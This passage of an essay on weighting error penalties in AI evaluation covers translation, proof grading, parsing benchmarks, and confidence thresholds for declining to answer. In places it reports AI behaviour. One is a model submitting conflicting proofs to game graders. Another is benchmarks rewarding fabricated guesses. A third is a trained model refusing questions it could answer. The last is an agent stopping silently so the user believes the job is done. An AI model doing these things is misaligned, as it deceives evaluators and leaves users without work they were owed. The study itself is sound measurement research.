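To find out how far, suppose an answer can contain at most *M* minor and *J* major errors. The hardest case is a comparison between an answer with one critical error and nothing else, and an answer with no critical errors but every possible lesser one. The first answer must still have the higher penalty, so

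*w*(critical) > *J* × *w*(major) + *M* × *w*(minor).

The critical weight must exceed the largest possible total of lesser penalties. If both answers contain critical errors, the shared ones cancel out and the same condition applies. Likewise, *w*(major) must exceed *M* × *w*(minor). P has six minor errors, so a major weight of 5 is too low and Q wins under a plain sum. With a weight of 7, P would win.

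If an answer can have up to *K* errors at each severity level, weights of 1, *K* + 1 and (*K* + 1)² give strict priority to severe errors, meaning that one error always outweighs all the less severe errors combined. The familiar 1/5/25 weights are the case where *K* is 4, so they give strict priority as long as no answer has more than four minor or four major errors.

Ranking models on their totals requires much wider gaps between weights. With 100 questions and at most one error per question, *K* is 100 and the formula gives weights of 1, 101 and 10,201. These weights rank the four models in the earlier example A, D, C, B, whereas 1/5/25 ranks them A, C, D, B. C and D both made two fabrications, but D ranks higher under strict priority because it made one fewer wrong-method error, even though C made six fewer slips. If the number of errors has no limit, no finite weights can guarantee strict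 priority, and the evaluator has to compare the counts level by level.

Within each segment, Freitag and colleagues came close to always ranking a more severe error above any number of less severe ones. With at most five errors per segment, minor errors could tie with one major error but never outweigh it. Minor punctuation errors had a weight of only 0.1, so five of them added up to 0.5, less than one ordinary minor error. The researchers wanted punctuation errors mainly to separate systems that were otherwise equal. Across segments, though, small errors can outweigh a more severe one. Eleven segments with one punctuation error each add up to 1.1 points, more than one ordinary minor error.

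Strict priority is easy to defend when comparing a lethal dose with some spelling mistakes, but harder when an answer has so many notation slips that nobody can follow it. It also makes a ranking depend on the rarest errors, so one error wrongly labeled "critical" can put a model behind another model that did worse on everything else.

### Marks out of seven

Graders of competition proofs usually start from zero instead and add credit for what the proof establishes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* uses the 0 to 7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a marking scheme from the official solutions, and experts used it as a guide when grading.

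One of these schemes is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad about the roots of a polynomial. It has three parts:

- **Checkpoints** add up to 7. A proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, and 2 each for a counting argument, for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and for proving a final lemma (a smaller result that the proof relies on).
- **Zero-credit items** are things that look like progress but earn nothing, such as stating a theorem or working through specific examples.
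- **Deductions** either take off a point, for a minor gap, or cap the mark. The cap is 6 if the proof doesn't justify the first step, 5 if the lemma is flawed, and 3 if the proof stops after the counting argument.

The grader applies only the largest deduction, as in the worst-error rule, and never lowers the mark below 0. If *C* is the credit from checkpoints, the final mark is either max(0, *C* − deduction) or min(*C*, cap). A proof that earns every checkpoint but has six minor gaps gets 6 out of 7, while one with a flawed lemma gets at most 5.

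Caps work well with checkpoints because they don't penalize a flaw that the proof has already lost points for. For example, a proof that is complete except for a worthless lemma misses that lemma's checkpoint and gets 5 points. A cap of 5 leaves that score unchanged, while a 2-point deduction would lower it to 3 for the same flaw.

The instructions for writing these schemes also suggest a cap of 5 out of 7 when a solution offers several proofs that contradict one another. The grader marks only the best proof, so without a penalty a model could submit several conflicting proofs and hope that one was right. The cap discourages this only when the best proof would otherwise earn 6 or 7, because lower marks are unaffected.

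### One cause, several errors

Double counting happens when a grader marks each effect of a single mistake as a separate error. Kocmi and colleagues cite the sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated into German with a verb for entering data. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two words as wrong, although the system made only one mistake.

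A plain sum is especially prone to counting one mistake several times. If Q's wrong formula appears on three lines and the grader marks all three, Q's penalty rises from 5 to 15, and P ranks above Q. Under the worst-error rule, Q's penalty stays at 5.

In proof marking, applying only the largest deduction stops deductions from adding up, but a solution can still miss checkpoints and receive a deduction for the same flaw. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, this happened to a DeepSeek-R1 solution to a Putnam problem. The solution analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

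A grader can reasonably deduct points in several places for one error. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in correct ones, and deliberately set heavier penalties for errors in fundamental steps. They note that a gap in such a step typically loses points under other criteria too. This is fair if the score is meant to show how much of the proof remains valid, but not if it is meant to count mistakes. To count mistakes, a grader can correct the suspected cause and see which of the other errors disappear.

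Annotators can also score a translation directly instead of using a formula. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark the errors in each translation and then give it an overall score from 0 to 100. They compared both the overall scores and weighted sums of the same annotators' error marks with a separate set of expert ratings. The overall scores agreed better with the experts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.227 against 0.170 for one group of annotators and 0.250 against 0.236 for another. The expert ratings were themselves weighted error counts, which should if anything have favoured the sums. However, all four correlations are low, and the second difference is small. An overall score also doesn't show how much each error counted, so nobody can recalculate it with different weights.

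## Where the penalty weights come from

Many evaluators take their penalty weights from an earlier paper. Others choose weights that keep a ranking stable or widen the gaps between models' scores, decide in advance how heavily to penalize each kind of error, or ask a panel of experts.

### Borrowed weights

An evaluator who borrows the weights 1/5/25 or 1/5/10 from other studies avoids suspicion of tuning them to favour a particular model, because the weights existed before the evaluator saw any results. Borrowing also makes the scores comparable with those of the other studies, but only if the weights apply to the same things.

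The 25 in 1/5/25 often doesn't mean the same thing from one paper to the next. Freitag and colleagues used it only for a segment too garbled to analyse, while MQM-APE and Magdy and colleagues' study of Arabic dialects use it for a single critical error. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context, and they expected the line between "major" and "critical" to be highly subjective in general-purpose translation.

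Researchers also disagree about which weights the MQM standard recommends. Freitag and colleagues reported a recommended weight of 10 for major errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) gives 5 for major errors and 10 for critical ones, while the MQM tutorial gives 5 and 25. Lommel and colleagues took 1/5/10 from an older industry scheme, and the numbers don't trace back to an experiment. Applying even a well-tested translation ratio to mathematics would need a new argument, because a minor error there might be a rounding slip rather than an awkward phrase.

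### Weights that keep the ranking stable

Freitag and colleagues tested weights for major errors from 1 to 10, keeping the weight for minor errors at 1. They resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each weight. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

Written out as an argument for the weight, this becomes:

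1. An evaluation should rank the systems in the same order if it uses a different sample of text.
2. It should also be able to tell the systems apart.
3. A major weight of 5 does best at these two things together.
4. Therefore, a major error should cost five times as much as a minor one.

The fourth statement doesn't follow from the first three, though those are reasonable. An alphabetical ranking is stable and gives every system a different rank, but it is unrelated to quality.

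Choosing weights for stability can even make them worse, because serious errors are often rare, and their counts then vary a lot between samples. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, Model X makes 100 slips and 6 fabrications, and Model Y makes 140 slips and 2 fabrications. The penalty for a slip is 1 point. The last column shows the estimated chance that a new sample of 1,000 questions would put the models in the same order, assuming that the two models' errors are independent.

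| Penalty for a fabrication | Score of X | Score of Y | Better | Same order in a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 142 | X | 99% |
| 5 | 130 | 150 | X | 84% |
| 25 | 250 | 190 | Y | 80% |

An evaluator who wanted the most stable ranking would choose a penalty of 1 and recommend Model X, which fabricates three times as often as Model Y. The ranking at a penalty of 25 is less stable because it depends heavily on only eight fabrications. This is a good reason to test the models on more questions rather than treat fabrications as slips.

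Freitag and colleagues gave a different kind of reason for the punctuation penalties. Minor punctuation errors get a penalty of only 0.1 because they don't change the meaning of a text and software can easily correct them. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it is a major error and gets the full 5 points. Readers can judge this reasoning because it is about the errors themselves. The researchers also accepted that the importance of each kind of error depends on what the translation is for.

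Qian and colleagues ran a similar search on 5,538 Chinese social media posts that Google Translate had put into English. Two professional translators had marked errors in how each translation conveyed the post's emotion. The researchers drew two random samples of 5,000 posts, with repeats allowed, ranked the scores in each, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho. They did this 1,000 times for each of four sets of weights. The average rho was 0.27 for 1/5/10 and about 0.05 for 1/3/9, 1/5/15 and 1/5/25, so they chose 1/5/10 as the most stable.

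This is weak evidence, because a rho of 0.27 is low even if it is the highest of the four. All the translations also came from one system, so the rankings compared posts and could not show whether the weights gave a stable order of systems.

It is also unclear what the similarity figure (rho) measures. A post gets the same score in every sample that contains it, so two samples should rank the posts they share in the same order under any weights. If the researchers instead paired posts by draw order, the pairs would be unrelated and rho would be close to 0 under any weights. Neither method explains why raising the critical penalty from 10 to 15 would reduce the similarity from 0.27 to 0.05.

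Qian and colleagues' second reason for choosing 1/5/10 was that it gave scores from −100 to 0, which let them reuse prompts written for a 100-point scale. This convenience has no bearing on how bad a critical error is.

*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, computes a continuous severity score from three parts, with hand-chosen weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Changing a weight by 0.1 moved the score by an average of at most 0.046. The published severity labels, from minor to critical, didn't change at all, because a separate rule assigns them without using these weights. The developers wrote that the results of a similar test on another hand-set formula were "not evidence" that the formula was better than the alternatives.

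### Weights that spread the models apart

Etzine, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks*, chose weights to distinguish models whose scores are too close together to be useful because they get nearly every question on a benchmark right. Their method, EMDM, gives more weight to the questions on which models differ. It weights groups of questions rather than types of error, but an evaluator could choose penalty weights in the same way.

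EMDM begins with a fairly weak model, Mistral 7B, which answers each question twice. The second time, its prompt includes the question with the correct answer. The researchers check each answer against the key and have GPT-4 judge the reasoning, so each attempt has one of four results and each question falls into one of 16 groups. An optimization program then gives each group a weight between 0.1 and 2.0, with higher weights for groups in which the scores of different models are further apart. A model's final score is

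EMDM = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …),

where *n* is the number of questions in a group, *c* is the number the model answered correctly, and *w* is the group's weight.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Mistral 7B scored 0.79 and GPT-4o scored 0.95 by ordinary accuracy. With EMDM, they scored 0.46 and 0.86. Two groups of questions that Mistral 7B had answered wrongly without help, with faulty reasoning, had 72% of the total weight, although they contained only 159 of the 1,166 questions (14%).

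The weights widened the gaps and changed some rankings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Mixtral-8x7B led Llama 3.1 8B 0.70 to 0.69 on accuracy but trailed it 0.48 to 0.52 on EMDM.

Spreading the scores helps if the heavily weighted questions test what the evaluator cares about, but a wide spread doesn't show that they do. Etzine and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, had an accuracy of 0.71 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.79 for Mistral 7B, but scored 0.51 with EMDM, while Mistral 7B scored 0.50. The weights were low for questions that every model except Qwen2-1.5B answered almost perfectly, so its failures on those questions barely lowered its score. The researchers left the model out of their main experiments because they thought its score was "higher than it merits", a judgement they had to base on some standard other than spread.

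The limits on the weights need their own justification. Raising the maximum from 2.0 to 5.0 separated the models further, but the researchers warned that setting it too high could be counterproductive. Much of the spread in scores didn't require optimization. When they set the weights by hand, giving 0.1 to questions that Mistral 7B answered and reasoned through correctly and 2.0 to those where both its answer and reasoning were wrong, Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and GPT-4o scored 0.91.

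Applying this method to error types could reverse the order of severity. In the four-model example, the gaps between all six pairs of models add up to 48 for slips, 22 for wrong methods and only 3 for fabrications. An evaluator who wanted to spread the scores would therefore give slips the highest penalty and fabrications the lowest.

### A policy written in advance

People can often judge how serious an error is without being able to write a formula for it. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore state how much each kind of error should lower a score before they design the scoring formula. Their benchmark tests document parsers, programs that turn pages into text and tables other software can use. The policy has four levels, with scores out of 100.

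| Level | Meaning | Required fall in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | At least 10 | A changed amount |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | A missing value |
| Minor | Preserves the meaning | 1 to 25 | A typo |
| Benign | Same information in another form | None | A table in a different markup language |

To test a formula, the researchers made one change to a correct output, such as turning $4,200 into $4,700, and checked whether the score fell by the target amount. They wrote 330 kinds of change and graded all but 24, whose severity depended too much on how someone would use the text. An AI coding agent proposed revisions to the scoring program, and the researchers kept those that brought the scores closer to the targets. For example, the program at one point treated a change from 35 to 3.5 in a table as rewording. After they fixed this, the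 share of tested tables in which the error lowered the score by at least 10 points rose from 56% to 98%.

For five of the benchmark's six parts, the final score for a page is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the parser recovered. The other is a severity cap, which on a short page is

cap = max(0, 100 − 10*C* − 5*M* − min(15, *m*)),

where *C*, *M* and *m* are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors. On long pages, most errors after the first at each level cost less. Five wrong numbers in a text of 300 tokens lower the cap to 50, but in a text of 1,200 tokens they lower it only to 76.7.

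The penalties in the cap are in the ratio 1/5/10, like the old industry weights. Doulcet and colleagues say they adjusted the penalties to meet the policy's targets, but 10, 5 and 1 are also the minimum falls the policy requires. The ratio therefore needs the same justification as the policy, which the researchers call "expert judgment, not a measurement". When measuring how much formatting a parser recovered, they instead use penalties of 1.0 for a critical error, 0.5 for a major one and 0.2 for a minor one, so that repeated minor errors have more influence.

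The policy doesn't require larger penalties for worse errors. A formula that took off 12 points for any error, from a typo to a reversed meaning, and nothing for benign changes would meet every target in the table. The targets work well for detecting formulas that penalize harmless changes or barely respond to serious errors, but they can't be used to show that 1/5/10 is better than equal penalties.

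The researchers summarize how well a formula follows the policy as

compliance = 100 × (1 − 0.5*v*₁ − 0.3*v*₂ − 0.2*v*₃ − *v*₄),

where *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the shares of critical, major, minor and benign tests that it fails. A formula that never lowers the score gets 0, and so does one that takes off 12 points for every change, including benign ones. The ParseBench-2 formulas scored between 82 and 97.2 on the six sets of tests. The best alternative scored 58.2 on tables, and none scored above 37.4 on any other set. On formatting, the new formula met the target in 96% of critical cases, compared with 5% for the formula in the first version of the benchmark.

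These results show that the method can make a formula follow a policy. But the researchers measured compliance on the same tests they used to develop the formulas, so compliance would probably be lower on new kinds of error. They have not yet tested whether the scores predict problems for people or software using the parsed documents.

Doulcet and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the results, because they work at LlamaIndex, which sells document parsing. Its LlamaParse product came first with 90.1 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the best general-purpose model with 85.7. Most of LlamaParse's lead over Claude came from charts, where it scored 92.6 and Claude scored 74.1. Without charts, its average lead would be 1.5 points.

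The researchers also publish the average number of errors per page, so readers can try other penalties. LlamaParse made 0.63 critical, 1.85 major and 3.84 minor errors per page, and Claude made 0.75, 1.45 and 4.02. Adding these up with weights of 1/5/10 for minor, major and critical errors gives LlamaParse 19.4 penalty points and Claude 18.8, so Claude is slightly ahead. At 1/5/25, LlamaParse is ahead with 28.8 points to Claude's 30.0. This calculation is cruder than the official score because it leaves out one of the six parts and doesn't adjust for long pages. The order of the top two can therefore depend on the company's choices, though this doesn't show that the company chose the weights to favour its product.

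### Asking experts

Experts know which mistakes cause trouble in their field, and averaging several people's judgements should reduce the effect of individual quirks. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, finance experts sorted the rubric items (the requirements that a grader checks) into four levels of importance and set the weight of each category. A fixed formula then turned these choices into percentages. The accuracy of the final calculation counts for up to 10.36% of the total, about 130 times the 0.08% for using the right file extension. The developers acknowledge that the numbers fed into the formula "were set by judgment".

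In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger panel of 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information in a radio message. They rescaled the average ratings and rounded them into tiers. An aircraft's call sign, its altitude and the runway each have a weight of 1.0, a heading has 0.8, and a speed or radio frequency has 0.4. The researchers say the weights represent relative importance, not the probability of an accident.

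They then compared several scores with controllers' separate ratings of 200 model outputs. A standard score that treats every piece of information equally had a correlation of 0.44 with those ratings. A weighted average had a correlation of 0.59, but it also checked whether the model had attached each piece of information to the right instruction, so the weights may not explain the whole improvement. A geometric average with the same weights, in which one serious omission can bring the whole score close to zero, had a correlation of 0.68, so the averaging method mattered as well as the weights. When one instruction had a wrong altitude, the ordinary weighted average still gave a score of 0.68, while the geometric average gave 0.02.

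Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested weights that other people had already chosen. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts for office and programming tasks and asked a panel of five to label each rubric item essential or not. Each item's score was

(essential votes − 2.5) ÷ 2.5,

which runs from −1 if nobody considers it essential to 1 if everybody does. They then used Spearman's rho to compare these scores with the weights in the rubric. In 12 rubrics, every item had the same score, so there was nothing to compare. The average for the other 48 was 0.195, and in ten of them the correlation was negative, meaning that the less essential items tended to have higher weights.

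GPT-5.5 simulated all five panel members, however, in expert roles it had invented for each task, such as a paramedic and a cardiologist for a task on emergency heart care. The correlation doesn't show which side is wrong when the human author and the simulated experts disagree. The votes also measure agreement rather than importance. An item that all five consider barely essential scores 1, while an item that three consider vital and two consider unnecessary scores 0.2.

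Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of the total score an answer could keep if it failed one item that most of the panel considered essential but met every other requirement. For the lowest-weighted such item in each rubric, the average was 95%. Calling an item essential therefore doesn't mean an answer must meet it to score well, though long rubrics tend to have high figures because each item has only a small share of the weight.

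### Order and ratio

Experts can usually defend how they rank errors by severity, but ratios are much harder to defend. A finance expert can explain why a wrong total is worse than a wrong file extension, and an air traffic controller can explain why confusing two aircraft is worse than getting a radio frequency wrong. To defend a ratio, the finance expert would also have to explain why the wrong total is 130 times as bad, rather than 50 or 300.

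Ratings from 0 to 10 don't solve this problem. A controller who rates one error 8 and another 4 thinks the first is worse, but not necessarily twice as bad, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The controllers' weights imply that three wrong frequencies, at 0.4 each, are worse than one wrong call sign at 1.0. Some controllers may agree, but rating each error separately doesn't show whether they do.

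A better way to find a ratio is to ask people to choose between combinations of errors. Chang and colleagues did something close to this by showing controllers pairs of outputs in which the output with more matching text was less safe. The weighted average matched the controllers' choices 64% of the time, and the geometric average 76%. Similar questions about different numbers of errors could show roughly how many wrong frequencies a controller considers as bad as one wrong call sign.

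Tests based on rank correlation can't show which ratio between weights is right because they use only the order of the weights. Weights of 1/2/3 and 1/5/25 get the same Spearman's rho when compared with any panel's ranking, although the first set puts model B third in the four-model example and the second puts it last. Aich and colleagues saw this limitation when they moved weight from essential items to inessential ones in three increasing amounts. The average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 after the smallest change and was −0.56 after both larger ones, while the essential items' share of the weight fell from 47% to 25% to 8% over the three changes.

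### The case for equal weights

If nobody can defend a ratio, an evaluator might give every error the same penalty. Equal weights are easy to explain and leave little room for tuning. Disagreements about severity also don't affect the score, because an error gets the same penalty whether the grader calls it major or critical.

Equal weights are also a choice of ratio. They treat a fabrication as exactly as bad as a slip, when experts can usually defend saying that it is worse, though not how much worse. Equal weights make more sense for two types of error that experts can't rank, such as a missing case and a misread condition.

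Even when every rubric item has the same weight, a category with more items has more influence on the score. If a rubric has one item for the correct total and ten for layout, layout counts ten times as much. Doulcet and colleagues found an example in the first version of their benchmark, which had a separate formatting rule for each marked piece of text and accepted only one way of writing bold type. On a page with many bold labels, a parser that used another valid notation could lose up to 67 points.

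An evaluator who can justify only the order of errors by severity could use a scale with small steps that keeps that order, such as 1/2/3, and publish how often each model makes each type of error so that readers can apply other weights. To justify a particular ratio between two penalties, the evaluator needs to measure both errors in a common unit, such as the money or time lost to each.

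## Deriving a penalty from the cost of a mistake

The best justification for a penalty weight is that it equals the average loss an error causes in a particular use. If an error does harm only when nobody notices it,

penalty weight = chance that nobody catches the error × cost if nobody does.

Suppose a company uses a model to draft reports, and any error that reaches a client costs $100. An editor reads every draft and catches 90% of slips but only 50% of fabrications, because an invented figure can look as plausible as a real one. A slip then costs 0.1 × $100 = $10 on average, and a fabrication costs 0.5 × $100 = $50. A fabrication is therefore five times as costly as a slip on average, although the two do equal damage when they reach a client.

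Only the checking changes in the next table. The last two columns give the total cost of Model X (100 slips and 6 fabrications) and Model Y (140 slips and 2 fabrications) from the stability example.

| Who checks the drafts | Slips caught | Fabrications caught | Cost per slip | Cost per fabrication | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An editor | 90% | 50% | $10 | $50 | $1,300 | $1,500 |
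| An editor, and a program that redoes the sums | 99% | 50% | $1 | $50 | $400 | $240 |
| An editor, and a program that looks up sources | 90% | 95% | $10 | $5 | $1,030 | $1,410 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | $100 | $100 | $10,600 | $14,200 |

The ratio of the penalty for a slip to the penalty for a fabrication goes from 1:5 to 1:50, then to 2:1, and finally to 1:1. The errors are the same throughout, so the ratio depends on how the model is used. A company that buys the arithmetic checker should also switch from Model X to Model Y.

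The formula multiplies two of the grounds for severity, consequences and noticeability. It can also include the cost of corrections. If the editor spends $5 of working time on each error caught, a slip costs $10 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50 and a fabrication costs $52.50, which lowers the ratio to about 1 to 3.6.

A penalty based on average cost counts ten losses of $100 the same as one loss of $1,000. A firm that one bad report could ruin should set a higher penalty for the rare, expensive error. Adding up the penalties also assumes that the editor's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on the others, but an editor who finds one invented source will probably check the rest.

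### The confidence threshold

The calculation is simplest when every wrong answer is equally harmful and a model may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, so *k* is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one.

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. That is at least 0, the score for declining, when

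*p* ≥ *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

With *k* = 4, a model should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. The threshold is 50% for *k* = 1 and 90% for *k* = 9. For *k* = 0, which is plain accuracy, the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input. Adam Kalai and three colleagues made it prominent in the debate about language models with *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argued that benchmarks encourage models to make things up, because a wrong guess and "I don't know" both score 0 while a correct guess scores 1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. They proposed stating the threshold and penalty in each question, so that a model could use them to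 decide whether to guess.

The paper mistakenly suggests a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3. It also describes an equivalent scheme in which wrong answers earn 0 and declining to answer earns *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), so a penalty of 3 becomes 75% credit for declining. Both schemes rank models identically because one is a rescaling of the other.

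To get *k* from real costs, an evaluator compares each outcome with declining. If a right answer saves a clinic $10, a wrong one costs it $40 and declining costs nothing, *k* is 4. If declining instead costs $5 of staff time to find the answer, a right answer is $15 better than declining and a wrong one is $35 worse. This lowers *k* to 2.3 and the threshold to 70%.

### The penalty at which two models tie

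If a model gets a share *c* of questions right and a share *w* wrong, its score is *c* − *kw*. Two models tie when their scores are equal, so the crossover weight is

*k* = (difference in accuracy) ÷ (difference in error rate).

Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A more cautious model gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. They tie when the penalty *k* is (50 − 40) ÷ (50 − 20) = 1/3. The bolder model scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and the cautious one does if it is larger.

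If the cautious model's 60 answers match the bolder one's, the bolder model got 10 right and 30 wrong on the remaining 40 questions. Its accuracy there was 25%, which is also the confidence threshold for *k* = 1/3. The extra guesses were therefore worth making only if the penalty is below the crossover. If one model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it scores higher at every penalty, so there is no crossover above zero.

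A model can also tie with a policy of declining every question, which always scores 0. The tie occurs when *k* = *c* ÷ *w*, which is 1 for the bolder model and 2 for the cautious one. When *k* is above 2, both models score below 0, so a user would do better using neither.

*AusClinBench* publishes the rates needed for this calculation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 got 61.8% of questions right and 23.5% wrong, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max got 64.7% right and 32.4% wrong. They tie at a penalty of *k* = 2.9 ÷ 8.9, or about 0.33, and Kimi K2.6 leads at any higher penalty. Kimi K2.6 ranked 19th by accuracy among the 25 models tested through the same software route, but it would rank 14th at *k* = 4, largely because it declined 14.7% of the questions. Many of these models score too close together for the benchmark to separate them reliably. GPT-6 Astra Pro, with 92.7% right and 6.6% wrong, would outscore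 a model that declined every question at any penalty up to 14.

### Re-scored leaderboards

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose a penalty of 1 for a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions,

with no points either way for declined or partly correct answers. They adapted a suggestion from an earlier benchmark, SimpleQA, to subtract some penalty for each wrong answer, and set the penalty equal to the reward for a right one. This makes the index easy to read, because a score above zero means more right answers than wrong ones. But they didn't derive it from the cost of errors, and one penalty is unlikely to suit both a legal question and a question about a programming language.

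Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it is rare in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

In August 2026, Che and colleagues re-scored published results from four groups of models at different penalties. They found eight pairs of models that swapped places at penalties below 2.3, and singled out two of the crossovers, at 0.041 and 0.834, as informative. At 0.834, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39%. Those accuracies match Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 (high) on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 got about 49.4% of the questions wrong and Haiku about 21.8%, so their scores are equal at a penalty of (39 − 16) ÷ (49.4 − 21.8), or about 0.83.

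Che and colleagues point out that two score lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so reversals are bound to exist, though the crossing can be at a negative penalty, which no evaluator would use. These two crossovers matter because both are below 1, the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. A reader who thinks wrong answers are only half as bad as that penalty implies would rank the models differently. But Haiku overtakes GPT-5 only once the penalty passes 0.834, and at that point both models already score about −2, so a user would do better to ignore both.

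The same problem is more obvious in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which re-scores results on SimpleQA for eight models from 2024. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | −5.4 | −53.5 | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | −22.6 | −83.4 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −7.2 | −43.3 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
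| Claude 3 Sonnet | −13.6 | −32.9 | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% |

Among all eight models, o1-preview falls from first place to fifth when the penalty rises from 1 to 2. Claude 3 Sonnet rises from fourth to first because it declined so many questions, although it was right on fewer than a quarter of those it attempted. When every score is negative, a higher penalty mostly rewards declining to answer, and the useful finding is that no model is good enough for a use that calls for that penalty.

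### Telling models the penalty

Re-scoring applies a new penalty to the same answers. If a model were told the penalty before answering, it could guess more when the penalty was low and less when it was high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that one model could then be best at every penalty, whereas there is a trade-off between bold and cautious models when the penalty is unstated.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They added instructions corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

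They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. On the ordinary benchmark, this reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where the models had to guess, they chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

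Smaller open models responded much less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90%, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered the share of questions they declined by 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" had a far larger effect, raising the share declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that wording, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by only 0.8 points.

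Such a high starting rate left little room for an increase. But with the same wording, Moon also tested four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions, and a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. An evaluator who saw only a high rate of declining might wrongly conclude that the model was following the threshold.

Moon got better control by applying the threshold outside the model. A program took the model's own assessment of each answer and adjusted it, using questions with known answers, to estimate the probability that the answer was right. It then kept only answers whose estimated probability was above the threshold, which left 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method needs suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it scored worse at a threshold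 of 75% than declining every question would have.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also found that wording mattered more than the size of the penalty. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so declining was always the best choice. On questions it had consistently solved before, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. Telling it explicitly to decline if no option was valid reduced the rate from 23.5% to 12.8%. But the penalties were mild, with implied thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33% if a right answer was worth four points throughout, as in the main experiment.

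A mild penalty may also explain why the ranking in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions, stayed close to the accuracy ranking. Its instructions described negative marking, a system from school exams that deducts 1 ÷ (*n* − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with *n* options. With four options, the penalty is 1/3 and the threshold for answering is 25%, the success rate of a blind guess. A model that can rule out even one option should therefore answer, just as it should under plain accuracy.

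Training a model on these penalties can instead make it stop answering questions it would get right. Che and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a mixture in which 80% of the questions were ones it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, it had almost stopped answering the other 20% as well, although it still got about 95% of those right when forced to answer. In two of three runs, its average score rose towards zero as it stopped answering, so the training looked successful. This didn't happen when they trained the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applied the threshold only afterwards.

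### Silence and refusal

The value of declining varies too. If an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, stops without telling the user, the user may believe the job is done.

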